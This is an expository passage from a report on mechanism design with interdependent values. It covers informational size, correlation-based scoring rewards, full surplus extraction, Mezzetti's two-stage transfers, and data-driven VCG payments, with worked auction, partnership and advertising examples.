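McLean and Postlewaite start from the earlier pivot transfer whose extra term uses the agent's own report, as if the others would still have the agent's information if the agent were absent. They call this the generalised VCG mechanism, but other economists use similar names for the critical-value auction, which charges different prices.

As before, a lie about the signal can only lower the true total surplus. It can raise the agent's payoff only by changing the designer's estimates of what the others get from the chosen decision and of what they would get without the agent. Suppose each agent's payoff from a decision lies between 0 and $M$. Then neither estimate can change by more than $M(n-1)$ times the change in the posterior, so the gain from lying is at most

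$$2M(n-1)\,\lVert P(\cdot \mid s) - P(\cdot \mid s') \rVert.$$

The double bars stand for the sum, over all states, of the absolute changes in probability. The bound can be loose. In the earlier sale to three bidders, bidder 1 gained 48 by cutting the probability of the good state from 0.8 to 0.2. The probabilities of the two states each change by 0.6, so the distance is 1.2, and with $M = 100$ the bound is 480.

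If no agent can change the posterior when the others are honest, the bound is zero and truthful reporting is an ex-post (and hence a posterior) equilibrium. This happens when the others' signals already contain everything an agent knows about the state, for example when several farmers hold copies of one soil survey. If there are only two farmers and their reports conflict, the designer can't tell who lied. McLean and Postlewaite's mechanism then imposes an outcome that is worth nothing to anyone, so neither farmer gains by causing a conflict. The designer must have such an outcome and be willing to impose it.

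### Informational size

Complete redundancy is rare, so McLean and Postlewaite measure how far a problem is from it. The informational size of agent $i$ is the smallest number $\nu_i$ such that, for any signal the agent has and any false signal it reports, the false report changes the posterior by more than $\nu_i$ with probability at most $\nu_i$. The agent computes this probability from its own signal, assuming the others report honestly.

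Suppose three firms test an oil tract, the prior chance of oil is 50 per cent, and each test is right 80 per cent of the time. Firm 1 gets a good result and considers reporting a bad one. The other two tests agree with probability 0.68, in which case the lie moves the chance of oil by 18 percentage points, a distance of 0.37. They disagree with probability 0.32, in which case the lie moves the chance of oil from 0.8 to 0.2, a distance of 1.2. The probability of a change above 0.37 is therefore 0.32, and firm 1's informational size is 0.37.

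With 21 firms instead of three, the informational size falls to about 0.03. It falls to 0.02 with three firms if each test is right 99 per cent of the time. An agent can therefore be very well informed but informationally small, because the others know nearly the same things.

A mechanism is weakly $\varepsilon$-ex-post incentive compatible if, for each type and each false report, the probability of gaining more than $\varepsilon$ from the lie is at most $\varepsilon$. McLean and Postlewaite prove that the generalised VCG mechanism has this property for any given $\varepsilon$ if every agent's informational size is small enough. Their proof requires a size below both $\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon / (2M(n-1))$. This is demanding, since with $n = 21$ firms, payoffs of up to $M = 100$ and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the size would have to be below 1/80,000.

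The definition also uses the same number for an amount of money and a probability, so its strength depends on the unit of currency. It also allows an agent to gain a great deal from a lie, as long as such a gain is unlikely.

### How much the two partners can gain

The gain can be calculated exactly in the example with quadratic losses. Two partners choose how much to order, and partner 1 prefers a larger order than partner 2 does. Let $D$ be half the gap between their tastes, and suppose partner 1 can shift the posterior mean of demand by at most $\delta$.

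Partner 1 may lie about its taste as well. Suppose it raises the mean by $e$ and reports a taste gap of $2a$ instead of $2D$. The order then falls short of its ideal by $2D - a - e$, and its pivot payment is $a^2$. Its total cost is

$$(2D - a - e)^2 + a^2.$$

For a given $e$, the best choice is $a = D - e/2$, which brings the cost down to $(2D - e)^2/2$. Honesty costs $2D^2$, so the lie gains

$$2D^2 - \tfrac12(2D - e)^2 = 2De - \tfrac12 e^2.$$

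This rises with $e$ until $e = 2D$. If $\delta \le 2D$, partner 1 shifts the mean as far as it can, and its largest possible gain is $2D\delta - \delta^2/2$.

With the earlier tastes of 3 and 1, $D = 1$. If the true mean is 10 and $\delta = 0.1$, partner 1 raises the mean to 10.1 and reports a taste of 2.9. The order rises from 12 to 12.05, and partner 1's total cost falls from 2 to 1.805, a gain of 0.195. Lying about the mean alone would gain 0.19. The lie about taste helps because it offsets the lie about the mean, so a taste of 2.9 and a mean of 10.1 still imply partner 1's true ideal order of 13.

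The lie raises the partners' combined loss from the order by only 0.005. But the gain is positive for every positive $\delta$, so truthful reporting is never exactly optimal. The calculation also requires a limit on $\delta$. McLean and Postlewaite assume that each agent has finitely many possible signals. If a partner could report any number as its test result, it might be able to move the mean as far as it liked, no matter how many other partners there were.

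### Rewards for reports that fit the others' reports

McLean and Postlewaite make honest reporting exactly optimal by adding a reward that depends on how well an agent's report fits the other agents' reports. This works because signals about a common state are usually correlated, so an agent with a good signal thinks the others probably have good signals too.

In the earlier example, three bidders value an object at 100, 80 and 60 in the good state and at nothing in the bad state, and their signals are right 80 per cent of the time. If bidder 1 has a good signal, reporting a bad one lowers its price by about 25 on average. Suppose the seller pays a reward to every bidder whose report is in the majority. Bidder 1 then gets the reward with probability 0.84 if it reports truthfully and 0.48 if it lies, so the reward must be at least 71 for it to report truthfully.

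A seller who doesn't know in advance which bidder will win must offer this reward to all three. The rewards then cost about 178 on average, while the sale brings in 40. If the signals are right 99 per cent of the time, a reward of about 2.4 is enough, and the total cost is about 7.

The general version uses a spherical scoring rule, which pays agent $i$

$$z_i(s) = c\,\frac{P(s_{-i} \mid s_i)}{\lVert P(\cdot \mid s_i) \rVert_2},$$

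where $c$ sets the scale and the denominator is the length of the belief $P(\cdot \mid s_i)$, treated as an arrow. Every report thus corresponds to an arrow of length 1, and the expected reward is largest when that arrow points in the direction of the agent's actual belief. With two firms, tests that are right 80 per cent of the time and $c = 1$, a firm that reports a good test gets 0.90 if the other firm reports the same and 0.43 if it doesn't. A firm with a good test therefore expects 0.75 from honesty and 0.58 from lying.

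If each of an agent's possible signals leads to a different belief about the others' signals, a large enough $c$ makes truthful reporting a Bayesian equilibrium. If informational size is also small compared with the differences between these beliefs, no reward needs to exceed $\varepsilon$, and the mechanism is also weakly $2\varepsilon$-ex-post incentive compatible. Rewards are never negative, so a truthful agent never expects a loss, even after learning the others' types.

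Small rewards to many agents could still add up to a large total. McLean and Postlewaite show that the total goes to zero as the number of agents grows if the signals are independent given the state, because informational size then shrinks exponentially, much faster than the number of agents increases. In their proof, each agent is scored against the report of just one other agent.

These results don't contradict the impossibility theorems, which concern either ex-post equilibrium or independent signals. In the urn example, where two agents count the red balls in separate boxes, the counts may be independent. Every report then earns the same expected score, so the rewards don't encourage truthful reporting.

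The rewards also don't rule out dishonest equilibria. If two bidders always report bad signals, the third can earn the majority reward only by doing the same. McLean and Postlewaite cite a 1986 example by Postlewaite and David Schmeidler in which a dishonest equilibrium makes every informed agent strictly better off.

McLean and Postlewaite (2002), in *Informational Size and Incentive Compatibility*, first applied informational size to economies in which people trade goods. They found that the conflict between honesty and efficiency becomes arbitrarily small as agents become informationally small. The 1999 draft by McLean and Postlewaite has an example with three sellers, each of whom owns one unit of a good and has a signal about its value. The good is worth 23 to a buyer and 20 to its seller in the high state, and 7 and 4 in the low state. The designer takes the majority report as the state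 and sets these prices:

| Seller's report | Majority reports high | Majority reports low |
|---|---|---|
| High | 22 | 5 |
| Low | 21 | 6 |

A seller who disagrees with the majority loses 1. But a seller with a low signal can gain 16 by reporting a high one if the other two sellers disagree with each other. Honest reporting is a Bayesian equilibrium only if each signal is right at least 97 per cent of the time, because the other two sellers then rarely disagree.

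### Eliciting the signals before the tastes

In a direct mechanism, agents have to report their payoffs from every decision in every state. With ten states and five decisions, that is 50 numbers. McLean and Postlewaite (2015), in *A Dynamic Non-direct Implementation Mechanism for Interdependent Value Problems*, a working paper that they published as an article in 2017, reduce this to five numbers and a signal by splitting the mechanism into two stages:

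1. Agents report their signals and receive the scoring-rule rewards. The designer computes the posterior and publishes it, but not the individual reports.
2. Agents use the posterior to work out what each decision is worth to them, and report those values. The designer then runs an ordinary VCG mechanism.

If agents report their signals honestly, stage 2 is only a private-value problem. Agents also reveal less about themselves, which matters if they worry about leaks or how the designer might use the data later.

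The rewards have to deter an agent from lying in stage 1 and then exploiting the lie in stage 2. An agent that has lied knows that the published posterior is wrong and can correct for this when it reports its values. Partner 1 does this when it raises the mean to 10.1 and then reports its true ideal order of 13, so the reward must outweigh a gain of 0.195, not 0.19. McLean and Postlewaite prove that suitable rewards make honesty in both stages a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which each agent's strategy is optimal at every stage, given beliefs that it updates by Bayes' rule.

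Scoring normally requires the designer to know how the signals are correlated. In an earlier draft, McLean and Postlewaite relax this requirement for problems with two states. The designer can set a majority reward knowing only the range of the signals' possible accuracy, because the reward can be made large enough for the whole range. However, the designer still needs a specific value for the accuracy to compute a posterior from the reports.

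Daddario, McLean and Postlewaite (2023), in *An Assignment Problem with Interdependent Valuations and Externalities*, apply the two-stage method to problems such as allocating radio spectrum. A telecoms firm's value for a band depends on uncertain future regulation and, because of interference, on which bands its rivals get. Each firm knows its own interference costs and has a private signal about the regulation. The government first collects the signals and publishes the posterior. It then asks firms to report their values and interference costs, assigns the bands and charges VCG payments.

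In this model, firms don't need to know their rivals' payoffs or even have beliefs about them. Once everyone has reported honestly in stage 1, honesty in stage 2 is optimal whatever the others report there. Daddario and colleagues' definition also requires honesty in stage 1 to be optimal whatever the others do. Scoring rules can't guarantee this, because a firm whose rivals all reported the opposite of their signals would earn a higher score by doing the same. The result therefore depends on the others being honest in stage 1. The rewards can be large when there are few firms, but their total shrinks faster than any power of $1/n$ as the number $n$ of firms and bands grows.

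### Bets that leave agents with nothing

A designer can also use correlation to take money from agents. *Full Extraction of the Surplus in Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Auctions* (Crémer and McLean, 1988) characterises when a seller can earn as much on average as it would if it knew every bidder's willingness to pay. *Correlated Information and Mechanism Design* (McAfee and Reny, 1992) extends the idea to a large class of problems and gives a necessary and sufficient condition for leaving agents with arbitrarily small gains in Bayesian equilibrium.

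*The relevance of private information in mechanism design* (Neeman, 2004) explains the method with two people who may jointly pay for a public good. Each values it at 0 or 1 with equal probability, and believes that the other has the same value with probability 2/3. The good costs 0.9, so it is worth providing if at least one of them values it at 1.

Neeman starts with a VCG mechanism that covers the cost on average and makes honesty a dominant strategy. A person with value 0 expects to lose 0.17, and a person with value 1 expects to gain 0.57. The designer then adds a bet on the other person's report. Each person receives 0.9 if the other reports a value of 0 and pays 1.3 if the other reports a value of 1. Because the two types have different beliefs, the bet is worth 0.17 to the low type and costs the high type 0.57, so both types expect a payoff of zero. Nobody's own report affects their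 bet, so honesty is still a dominant strategy.

One drawback is that a low type facing a high type pays 1.4 in total for something worth nothing to it. Another is that the designer has to know the beliefs exactly. If the probability of having the same value is really 0.6, a low type expects to lose 0.14 and will refuse to take part.

The bets also grow without limit as the types' beliefs become more alike. Suppose a bet must cost the low type nothing on average and the high type 1. If each agent thinks the other has the same value as their own with probability 2/3, the bet pays 1 when the other reports a low value and costs 2 when the other reports a high one. At a probability of 0.51, it pays 24.5 or costs 25.5. Neeman notes that such bets fail when agents are risk-averse, can't afford large losses or collude.

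McLean and Postlewaite's rewards also rely on a known common prior and grow when beliefs are close together. But the designer pays them, so they don't expose agents to losses. They also need a weaker condition on beliefs than full extraction does. Suppose an agent has three possible types, which assign probabilities 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 to the other agent having a high value. The middle type's expected payoff from any bet is the average of the other two types' expected payoffs, so no bet can break even for the middle type and lose money for both of the others. Full extraction can therefore fail, but the scoring rule behind McLean and Postlewaite's rewards still works because the three beliefs differ.

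The table compares what the mechanisms guarantee.

| Mechanism | Equilibrium | Can an honest agent expect a loss after learning the others' types? |
|---|---|---|
| Generalised VCG, zero informational size | Ex-post | No |
| Generalised VCG, small informational size | Approximately ex-post (weakly $\varepsilon$) | No |
| Generalised VCG with rewards | Bayesian; also weakly $2\varepsilon$-ex-post if informational size is small enough | No |
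| Two-stage mechanism | Perfect Bayesian | No |
| Crémer and McLean's auctions | Dominant-strategy or Bayesian, depending on beliefs | Yes |

### When beliefs do not reveal tastes

Neeman's main objection is that full extraction requires an agent's beliefs about others to determine its preferences. In the public-good example, this means that anyone who is optimistic about the other person's value must have a high value too. The objection would hold even if agents were risk-neutral, had unlimited funds and never colluded.

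Neeman adds a third type, which values the good at 0 but has the high type's beliefs. Bets can still reveal who is optimistic. If exactly one person is, the designer can ask that person to decide whether to pay the full cost of the good, and the decision will be efficient. But if both are optimistic, one person's value gives no further information about the other's. Each then has the usual reason to leave the cost to the other, and the designer can't always achieve efficiency. The efficiency loss goes to zero as the third type becomes rare. But in Neeman's general model, the probability of providing the good falls to zero as the number of people grows.

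Economists disagree about how common such cases are. Heifetz and Neeman (2006), in *On the Generic (Im)Possibility of Full Surplus Extraction in Mechanism Design*, argue that models in which beliefs determine preferences are atypical. *Beliefs, Payoffs, Information* concludes that they are typical when agents form beliefs about a rich enough set of facts by conditioning on what they know. The papers use different mathematical definitions of "typical", so both results can be right.

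Neeman's condition for full extraction fails in this report's setting because tastes are assumed to carry no information about the state. Two advertisers with the same click records but different earnings per click have the same beliefs about their rivals' records. But McLean and Postlewaite don't try to extract the full surplus. Their scoring rule only has to elicit the click records. The VCG payments then elicit the earnings per click and, as usual, leave the winner with a gain.

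## Transfers that wait for evidence about the state

McLean and Postlewaite's rewards deter lies by comparing each report with the others, so they don't work when signals are independent. A designer can also check reports against what happens after the decision. The decision usually has to be made before that evidence is available, so the designer chooses it from the reports, lets it take effect, and then settles the transfers. Misreporting a signal can then change the agent's transfer only by changing the decision.

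In the version of the house example where no price could make Bob always report truthfully, only he has inspected the house. It is worth 100 to Alice and 11 to Bob if its condition is good, and 1 to Alice and 10 to Bob if it is bad. Suppose that whenever Alice gets the house, the seller waits until she has lived in it and then pays Bob what it turned out to be worth to her.

- If the condition is good, Bob receives 100 by saying so and gets a house worth 11 by lying.
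- If the condition is bad, he gets a house worth 10 by saying so and receives 1 by lying.

He is therefore honest in both cases. The seller can also charge him a fixed fee of 10, which doesn't affect his choice, and charge Alice 100 when she gets the house. The seller then earns 10 in either condition.

### Asking agents what the decision was worth

Mezzetti (2004), in *Mechanism Design with Interdependent Valuations*, turned this idea into a general mechanism with two rounds of reports:

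1. Agents report their types, and the designer chooses the decision that is efficient according to those reports.
2. The decision takes effect, and each agent observes its own payoff from it.
3. Agents report these payoffs, and the designer pays each agent the sum of the payoffs that the others report, plus a term that the agent cannot influence.

Agent $i$'s transfer is therefore

$$t_i = \sum_{j \ne i} \hat u_j + h_i,$$

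where $\hat u_j$ is the payoff that agent $j$ reports in the second round.

To prove that honesty is an equilibrium, start with the second round. Agent $i$'s own payoff report doesn't enter its own transfer, so it loses nothing by telling the truth. In the first round, suppose the others are honest and agent $i$'s report leads to the decision $x'$. The others then experience and report their real payoffs from $x'$, so agent $i$ expects

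$$\sum_j v_j(x', \theta_j, s) + h_i.$$

This is the true total surplus plus a constant. There is no misvaluation term, because the transfer uses the payoffs the others actually experience, not payoffs calculated from agent $i$'s report. An honest report leads to the decision with the largest true surplus, so agent $i$ can't do better by misreporting.

The argument holds for every type profile and any number of signals per agent, and it does not require single crossing. However, as in the earlier mechanisms for interdependent values, truthful reporting is not a dominant strategy.

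In one of Mezzetti's examples, agent 1 privately knows its fixed cost $c$ and the quantity of oil $q$ in a tract. The tract is worth $2q - c$ to agent 1 and $q$ to agent 2, so agent 1 should get it when $q > c$. No price achieves this, because the two agents' values tie whenever $q = c$, and agent 1's value varies across those ties. But if agent 1 receives agent 2's reported payoff whenever agent 2 gets the tract, agent 1 chooses between $2q - c$ and $q$, and prefers the tract exactly when $q > c$.

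Agent 2 doesn't have to learn $q$ exactly. If agent 2's payoff is random with mean $q$, a risk-neutral agent 1 faces the same choice as if agent 2 had learned $q$.

Mezzetti's transfers also correct the incentive to gather information, which critical-value payments distorted. In the earlier example, bidder 2's signal was 4 and bidder 1 could do research to learn whether its own signal was 0 or 6. Under critical-value payments, the research was worth 1 to bidder 1 but only 0.5 to the group. Under Mezzetti's transfers with $h_i = 0$, bidder 1 expects 5.5 without research, because bidder 2 wins and bidder 1 receives a transfer equal to bidder 2's value, which averages $4 + 0.5 \times 3$. With research, bidder 1 receives 4 if its signal is 0 and wins an object worth 8 if its signal is 6, for an average of 6. The research is now worth 0.5 to bidder 1 as well, so bidder 1 will do it only if it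 costs less than 0.5.

### What the mechanism costs

Paying every agent the others' total payoff is expensive, and a pivot term is the obvious way to recover the money. But the designer can't ask the others what they would have got without agent $i$, because they experience only the decision that was made. Mezzetti's pivot term therefore subtracts the largest total payoff the others could have got under any decision and any type of agent $i$.

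In the running auction example with values $s_i + 0.5\,s_j$, let the signals be 10 and 4 and the largest possible signal be 12. Bidder 1 wins and pays $4 + 6 = 10$, which is what the object would be worth to bidder 2 if bidder 1's signal were 12. Bidder 2 loses, receives bidder 1's payoff of 12 and is charged $10 + 6 = 16$. Bidder 2 is therefore 4 worse off than if it had not taken part, despite reporting truthfully. The seller collects 14 in total, which is more than the object's value of 12 to bidder 1.

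When there is no outside seller, as when partners divide a company, the transfers should add up to zero. Mezzetti achieves this for independent types by charging each agent an amount whose average doesn't depend on that agent's report. This weakens the equilibrium, because honesty is then optimal only on average over the others' types. The designer also has to know how those types are distributed, and the budget balances only if everyone is honest.

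Mezzetti's "shoot the liar" auction has a counterpart to the condition that gave the easiest results in the literature on correlated signals. The bidder with the highest reported signal wins and pays its entire computed value. The loser pays a large fine if the winner's reported payoff contradicts the loser's reported signal, and nothing otherwise.

Suppose the signals are uniform between 0 and 1, and a bidder with signal 0.8 reports 0.7. It wins with probability 0.7 and saves 0.1 when it does, so the lie gains 0.07 on average before the fine. It loses with probability 0.3, in which case the winner notices that the object is worth slightly more than the reports implied, and the liar pays the fine. Any fine above 0.24 makes this lie unprofitable. Honest bidders earn zero, so the seller takes the full surplus even though the signals are independent.

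In a companion paper, Mezzetti (2007) gives conditions under which a seller can extract all or almost all of the surplus. Roughly, the other bidders' payoffs must have some chance of revealing each lie that would otherwise be profitable. But if payoffs contained random noise, fining every mismatch between reports and payoffs would also penalize honest bidders. Mezzetti's efficient mechanism can tolerate such noise.

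### Three objections

Agents have no positive reason to be honest in the second round. In the oil example, suppose $q = 1$ and agent 2 gets the tract. Agent 2 could report a payoff of 2 without lowering its own payoff, and agent 1 would receive an extra 1. Agent 1 would be willing to share this gain, so a small bribe could induce agent 2 to misreport. An agent with a grudge could also report too little.

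Nath and Zoeter (2013), in *A strict ex-post incentive compatible mechanism for interdependent valuations*, call this indifference a major weakness and propose a mechanism that makes honesty strictly better. This is difficult because the second report is needed to catch false first-round reports, so agents must be willing to contradict them. Fining agents for reporting a payoff that differs from the one predicted by the first-round reports would reward honesty if everyone had been honest in the first round. But if agent 1 had lied, agent 2 would avoid the fine by reporting the predicted payoff, which would hide the lie.

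Agents may also never observe their payoffs, though Mezzetti assumes that they eventually learn what a decision was worth to them. Kunimoto and Zhang (2020), in *Efficient Bilateral Trade with Interdependent Values*, object that someone who buys a work of art for how much others appreciate it won't learn its worth by owning it. But they note that employers learn how good workers are after hiring them and can then improve their contracts, as universities do with tenure. They also regard two-stage mechanisms as a theoretical benchmark, because if these can't achieve a goal, more realistic mechanisms almost certainly can't.

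Participation is a problem too. Kunimoto and Zhang study a seller with signal $s_1$ and a buyer with signal $s_2$, both independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The object is worth $s_1 + \gamma_1 s_2$ to the seller and $s_2 + \gamma_2 s_1$ to the buyer, where $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ are between 0 and 1. They want trade to occur whenever the buyer values the object more, the seller to receive what the buyer pays, and both parties to take part willingly once they know their own signals. No mechanism based on type reports alone can meet all these requirements in their example, and they prove that the balanced version of Mezzetti's mechanism can't either.

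To see why, let both weights be 0.5. The object is worth $5/6$ on average to whoever values it most. Each party receives that total value and pays a charge that averages half of $5/6$, or about 0.42. A seller with a signal of 1 never sells. It expects 0.83 from the mechanism but could stay out and keep an object worth 1.25 on average, so it needs a fixed payment of at least 0.42 to take part. A buyer with a signal of 0 never buys and expects to gain 0.08, so it would pay the seller at most 0.08.

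Kunimoto and Zhang solve this with a version of "shoot the liar" in which, apart from fines, money changes hands only when the object does. In the example with equal weights, the buyer pays its full reported value for the object. A buyer who understates its signal saves money on some trades but misses others, and the seller then discovers from its own payoff that the buyer lied. Honest buyers break even, and sellers keep all the gains from trade.

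The fines can't deter a buyer who would still get the object for certain after lying. If the seller's weight is 0.5 and the buyer's is 0.8, trade is always efficient when the buyer's signal is above 0.4. All buyers above 0.4 must then pay the same price, which can't exceed 0.80, the object's average value to a buyer at 0.4. But the object is worth 0.85 on average to a seller who faces these buyers, and the gains from selling to buyers below 0.4 are too small to make up the difference. The mechanism works whenever the buyer's weight is no larger than the seller's, and in some other cases, such as when the seller's weight is $1/3$ and the buyer's is $1/2$.

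Kunimoto and Zhang (2022) show in *Efficient bilateral trade via two-stage mechanisms* that if only the seller has private information, both Mezzetti's efficient mechanism and "shoot the liar" lead to efficient trade in which both parties participate voluntarily. For two-sided private information, Kunimoto and Zhang (2026), in *Efficient bilateral trade with interdependent values*, find conditions under which trade can be approximately efficient and others under which it can be exactly efficient.

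### Data-driven VCG

A designer who can observe the state, or estimate it, doesn't need the agents' payoff reports. Bergemann and colleagues developed this approach in a 2024 paper, which they presented at a conference the following July. Agents report their tastes and signals once. The designer chooses the efficient decision $x' = x^*(\theta', s')$, waits for an estimate $\hat\omega$ of the state, and computes

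$$t_i = \sum_{j \ne i} u_j(x', \hat\omega, \theta'_j) + h_i.$$

This is the Groves transfer with the others' payoffs evaluated at the evidence instead of the reported signals. The term $h_i$ may depend on the others' reports and on the evidence, as long as agent $i$ can't influence it.

Suppose first that the designer observes the state exactly, so that $\hat\omega = \omega$. Let the others be honest, and let agent $i$ report anything it likes. Given everyone's true types, the average of $u_j(x', \omega, \theta_j)$ is the posterior value $v_j(x', \theta_j, s)$, which depends on the real signals. Agent $i$'s expected payoff is therefore

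$$v_i(x', \theta_i, s) + \sum_{j \ne i} v_j(x', \theta_j, s) + h_i,$$

which is again the true surplus plus a constant. An honest report maximises it, so honesty is an ex-post equilibrium. The impossibility theorem from earlier doesn't apply, because it covers only transfers computed from reports. The proof does require that no agent's payoff depends on another agent's tastes, since the designer would then still have to rely on agent $i$'s report to value the decision for the others.

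Evidence about the state is more useful than payoff reports in one respect. It lets the designer work out what would have happened under other decisions. The pivot term can therefore be

$$h_i = -\sum_{j \ne i} u_j(x_{-i}, \omega, \theta'_j),$$

where $x_{-i}$ is the decision that the others would have made on the basis of their own reports. In the running auction, suppose that production records later reveal both signals. Bidder 1 wins and pays 9, which is what the object would really have been worth to bidder 2. It pays 9 even if it reports a signal of 6 instead of 10, so it has no reason to understate. Bidder 2 pays nothing. These are the payments that the naive pivot transfer would have charged honest bidders, but honesty is now optimal.

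An honest agent also has no reason to stay out. It receives the total surplus from the best decision, minus what the others would have received from $x_{-i}$. The best decision yields at least as much total surplus as $x_{-i}$, so the agent expects at least its own value for $x_{-i}$, which is zero in an auction.

### A charge for bias and a reward for information

The mechanism also repairs the example of the two partners who have to choose an order $x$. Without partner 1, partner 2 would order $\theta_2 + m(s_2)$, where $m(s_2)$ is the mean of demand given partner 2's signal alone. Once both partners know demand, partner 1's transfer is

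$$t_1 = -(x - \theta_2 - \omega)^2 + (m(s_2) - \omega)^2.$$

The first term charges partner 1 for partner 2's actual loss, and the second credits it with the loss that partner 2 would have suffered alone. If both are honest, the variance of demand cancels on average, which leaves

$$E[t_1 \mid s] = -\tfrac14(\theta_1 - \theta_2)^2 + \big(m(s) - m(s_2)\big)^2.$$

Partner 1 thus pays for its bias (the distance between its taste and partner 2's) and earns a reward for its information, based on how far its signal moved the estimate of demand.

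With tastes of 3 and 1 and a mean of 10, the charge is 1. If partner 2's signal alone would have put the mean at 8, the reward is 4, so partner 1 receives 3 on average. Its own loss from the order is 1, and it ends up with 2. (These figures again leave out the variance of demand.)

Suppose partner 1 tells the lie that worked before, claiming a taste of 1 and a mean of 12. It gets its ideal order of 13, so it loses nothing on the order itself. But partner 2's actual loss is 4, which cancels the reward. Partner 1 ends up with 0 instead of 2, and the difference equals the increase in the partners' combined loss from the worse order.

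The designer no longer has to distinguish taste from information. Partner 1 pays nothing for a claim about demand that turns out to be right on average, whatever its taste. But if both partners have valuable signals, the rewards can exceed the charges, and an outsider has to pay the difference.

### When the evidence is only an estimate

A designer rarely observes the state exactly. A thousand impressions give an estimate of an advertisement's click rate, not the rate itself. An estimate is unbiased if it is right on average whatever the state is. Bergemann and colleagues prove that an unbiased estimate is as good as the state itself when payoffs are affine in the state, that is, when

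$$u_j(x, \omega, \theta_j) = A_j(x, \theta_j) + B_j(x, \theta_j)\,\omega.$$

The errors in $\hat\omega$ then average out, so the expected transfer is the same as if the state were observed. Truthful reporting is still an exact equilibrium, even if the estimate is very noisy.

The partners' payoffs aren't affine, because their losses contain the square of demand. But suppose the estimate is $\hat\omega = \omega + \eta$, where the error $\eta$ has an average of zero and a variance of $\sigma^2$. The average of partner 2's estimated payoff is

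$$-(x - \theta_2 - \omega)^2 - \sigma^2.$$

The noise makes partner 2's loss look larger by the same $\sigma^2$ for every order. Partner 1's choice doesn't affect this increase, so an unbiased estimate is still enough. Only the part of the payoff that involves the decision has to be affine in the state.

Noise does matter when it interacts with the decision. Suppose agent 1 runs a factory with $x$ machines, each of which produces $\omega$ tonnes. Output is worth $a$ per tonne to agent 1, and it harms agent 2, who lives next door:

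$$u_1 = a x \omega, \qquad u_2 = -\tfrac12 (x\omega)^2.$$

Let $a = 1$, and suppose the reported signals correctly indicate that $\omega = 1$. The efficient number of machines is then $x = 1$, which gives a surplus of $1 - \tfrac12 = \tfrac12$. The designer sets $x$ equal to whatever $a$ agent 1 reports.

Now let the designer's later measurement of $\omega$ have an average of 1 and a variance of 1. The average of $\hat\omega^2$ is 2, so the estimated harm is $x^2$ on average, twice the true harm of $\tfrac12 x^2$. With $h_1 = 0$, agent 1 expects

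$$x - x^2,$$

which is 0 if it is honest and $\tfrac14$ if it reports $a = \tfrac12$. It therefore understates $a$, the factory runs at half the efficient scale, and the surplus falls from $\tfrac12$ to $\tfrac38$.

If the variance of the noise is known, the designer can correct the bias by subtracting the variance from $\hat\omega^2$. If it is unknown, the designer can instead multiply two independent, unbiased measurements of the state, since their product averages $\omega^2$. The designer therefore needs an unbiased estimate of the others' payoffs, and an unbiased estimate of the state is just one way to get it.

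### How much a lie can gain

When no such correction is available, more data still help. An estimate is consistent if it converges to the true state as data accumulate. Bergemann and colleagues prove that with a consistent estimate, truthful reporting is an $\varepsilon$-equilibrium, meaning that no agent can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by lying, and that $\varepsilon$ goes to zero as the estimate converges.

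The size of $\varepsilon$ depends on how badly the designer misjudges the others' payoffs. Suppose an error of 1 in the estimate changes any agent's payoff by at most $L$. For any decision, the designer's estimate of the others' total payoff is then off by at most $(n-1)L\,E|\hat\omega - \omega|$ on average. A lie can exploit this error twice, once by avoiding a decision that the designer undervalues and once by reaching a decision that the designer overvalues. The gain is therefore at most

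$$\varepsilon = 2(n-1)\,L\,E|\hat\omega - \omega|.$$

If the estimate is the average of $N$ independent measurements, its typical error and this bound both shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt N$, so a hundred times as much data cuts the bound by a factor of ten.

Actual gains can be much smaller. In the factory example, averaging $N$ measurements cuts the variance to $1/N$. Agent 1's best report is then $N/(N+1)$, and it gains

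$$\frac{1}{2N(N+1)}.$$

The gain is 0.25 with one measurement, as before, and less than 0.005 with ten. It shrinks this quickly because a small misjudgement leads to a small lie, which hardly changes the decision.

All this assumes that the agents can't influence the quality of the evidence, which isn't always true. Suppose the partners learn about demand from their sales. If they order 12 units and demand is 15, the records show only that demand was at least 12. A partner who argues for a small order then changes what the designer will learn as well as what the partners will sell. An oil tract is a more extreme case, since nobody learns how much oil it holds unless somebody drills.

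### Payments per click

Advertising is a natural application because clicks arrive soon after the decision and the platform records them itself. In the earlier case of a common click rate, an advertiser's payoff from the slot is its earnings per click times that rate, $\theta_i\omega$, which is affine in the rate. A single impression is therefore enough evidence, because counting a click as 1 and no click as 0 gives an unbiased estimate of $\omega$.

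The pivot transfer charges the winner what the slot would have been worth to the best of its rivals, which is the rival's $\theta_j$ for each click. Bergemann and colleagues show that this per-click price makes honesty an equilibrium with a common click rate. Recall the two types of advertiser 1 that defeated every price per impression when advertiser 2 earned 1 per click:

| Advertiser 1 earns per click | Click rate | Value of the slot to it | Expected payment at 1 per click | Buys? | Efficient? |
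|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.10 | Yes | Yes |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.24 | 0.30 | No | Yes |

The payment rises and falls with the true click rate, so it doesn't matter what advertiser 1 knows about the rate. The seller doesn't need to ask for the signals.

The per-click price fails when each advertisement has its own click rate. Suppose advertiser 1 earns $\theta_1 = 0.9$ per click and its signal indicates a click rate of $s_1 = 0.1$, while advertiser 2 earns $\theta_2 = 0.5$ per click and has a rate of $s_2 = 0.4$. The slot is worth 0.09 to advertiser 1 and 0.20 to advertiser 2, so advertiser 2 should win.

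To turn the pivot payment into a price per click, the seller has to divide the rival's value of 0.20 by the winner's reported click rate. If advertiser 1 reports a rate of 0.4, its computed value is 0.36, and it wins at a price of $0.20/0.4 = 0.5$ per click. But users click only a tenth of the time, so it pays 0.05 on average and gains 0.04. Reporting a rate of 1 lowers the price to 0.2 per click and raises the gain to 0.07. Either false report reduces the surplus from 0.20 to 0.09.

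If each advertiser's signal concerns only its own click rate, clicks on advertiser 1's advertisement are no longer evidence about what advertiser 2 has lost. Each advertiser then knows its own expected value, so the ordinary second-price auction works and the seller can charge per impression. Advertiser 1 would have to pay 0.20 for a slot worth 0.09 to it, so it would rather lose.

If the signals also carry information about rivals' click rates, the seller can use the general transfer. A losing advertiser then receives the value of the winner's actual clicks, minus a term computed only from the other advertisers' reports. This is harder to run because the seller has to settle payments with the losers as well as the winner.

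### Content written by language models, and other uses

Bergemann and colleagues also apply the mechanism to content generated by large language models. Suppose several companies want to influence a chatbot's answer to a user. Each company knows how much it would earn if the user took an interest in its product, and may also know something about what such users want. The decision is the text, and the user's reaction to it is evidence about the state. The service can therefore write the answer using the companies' reports and settle the payments after seeing how the user responds.

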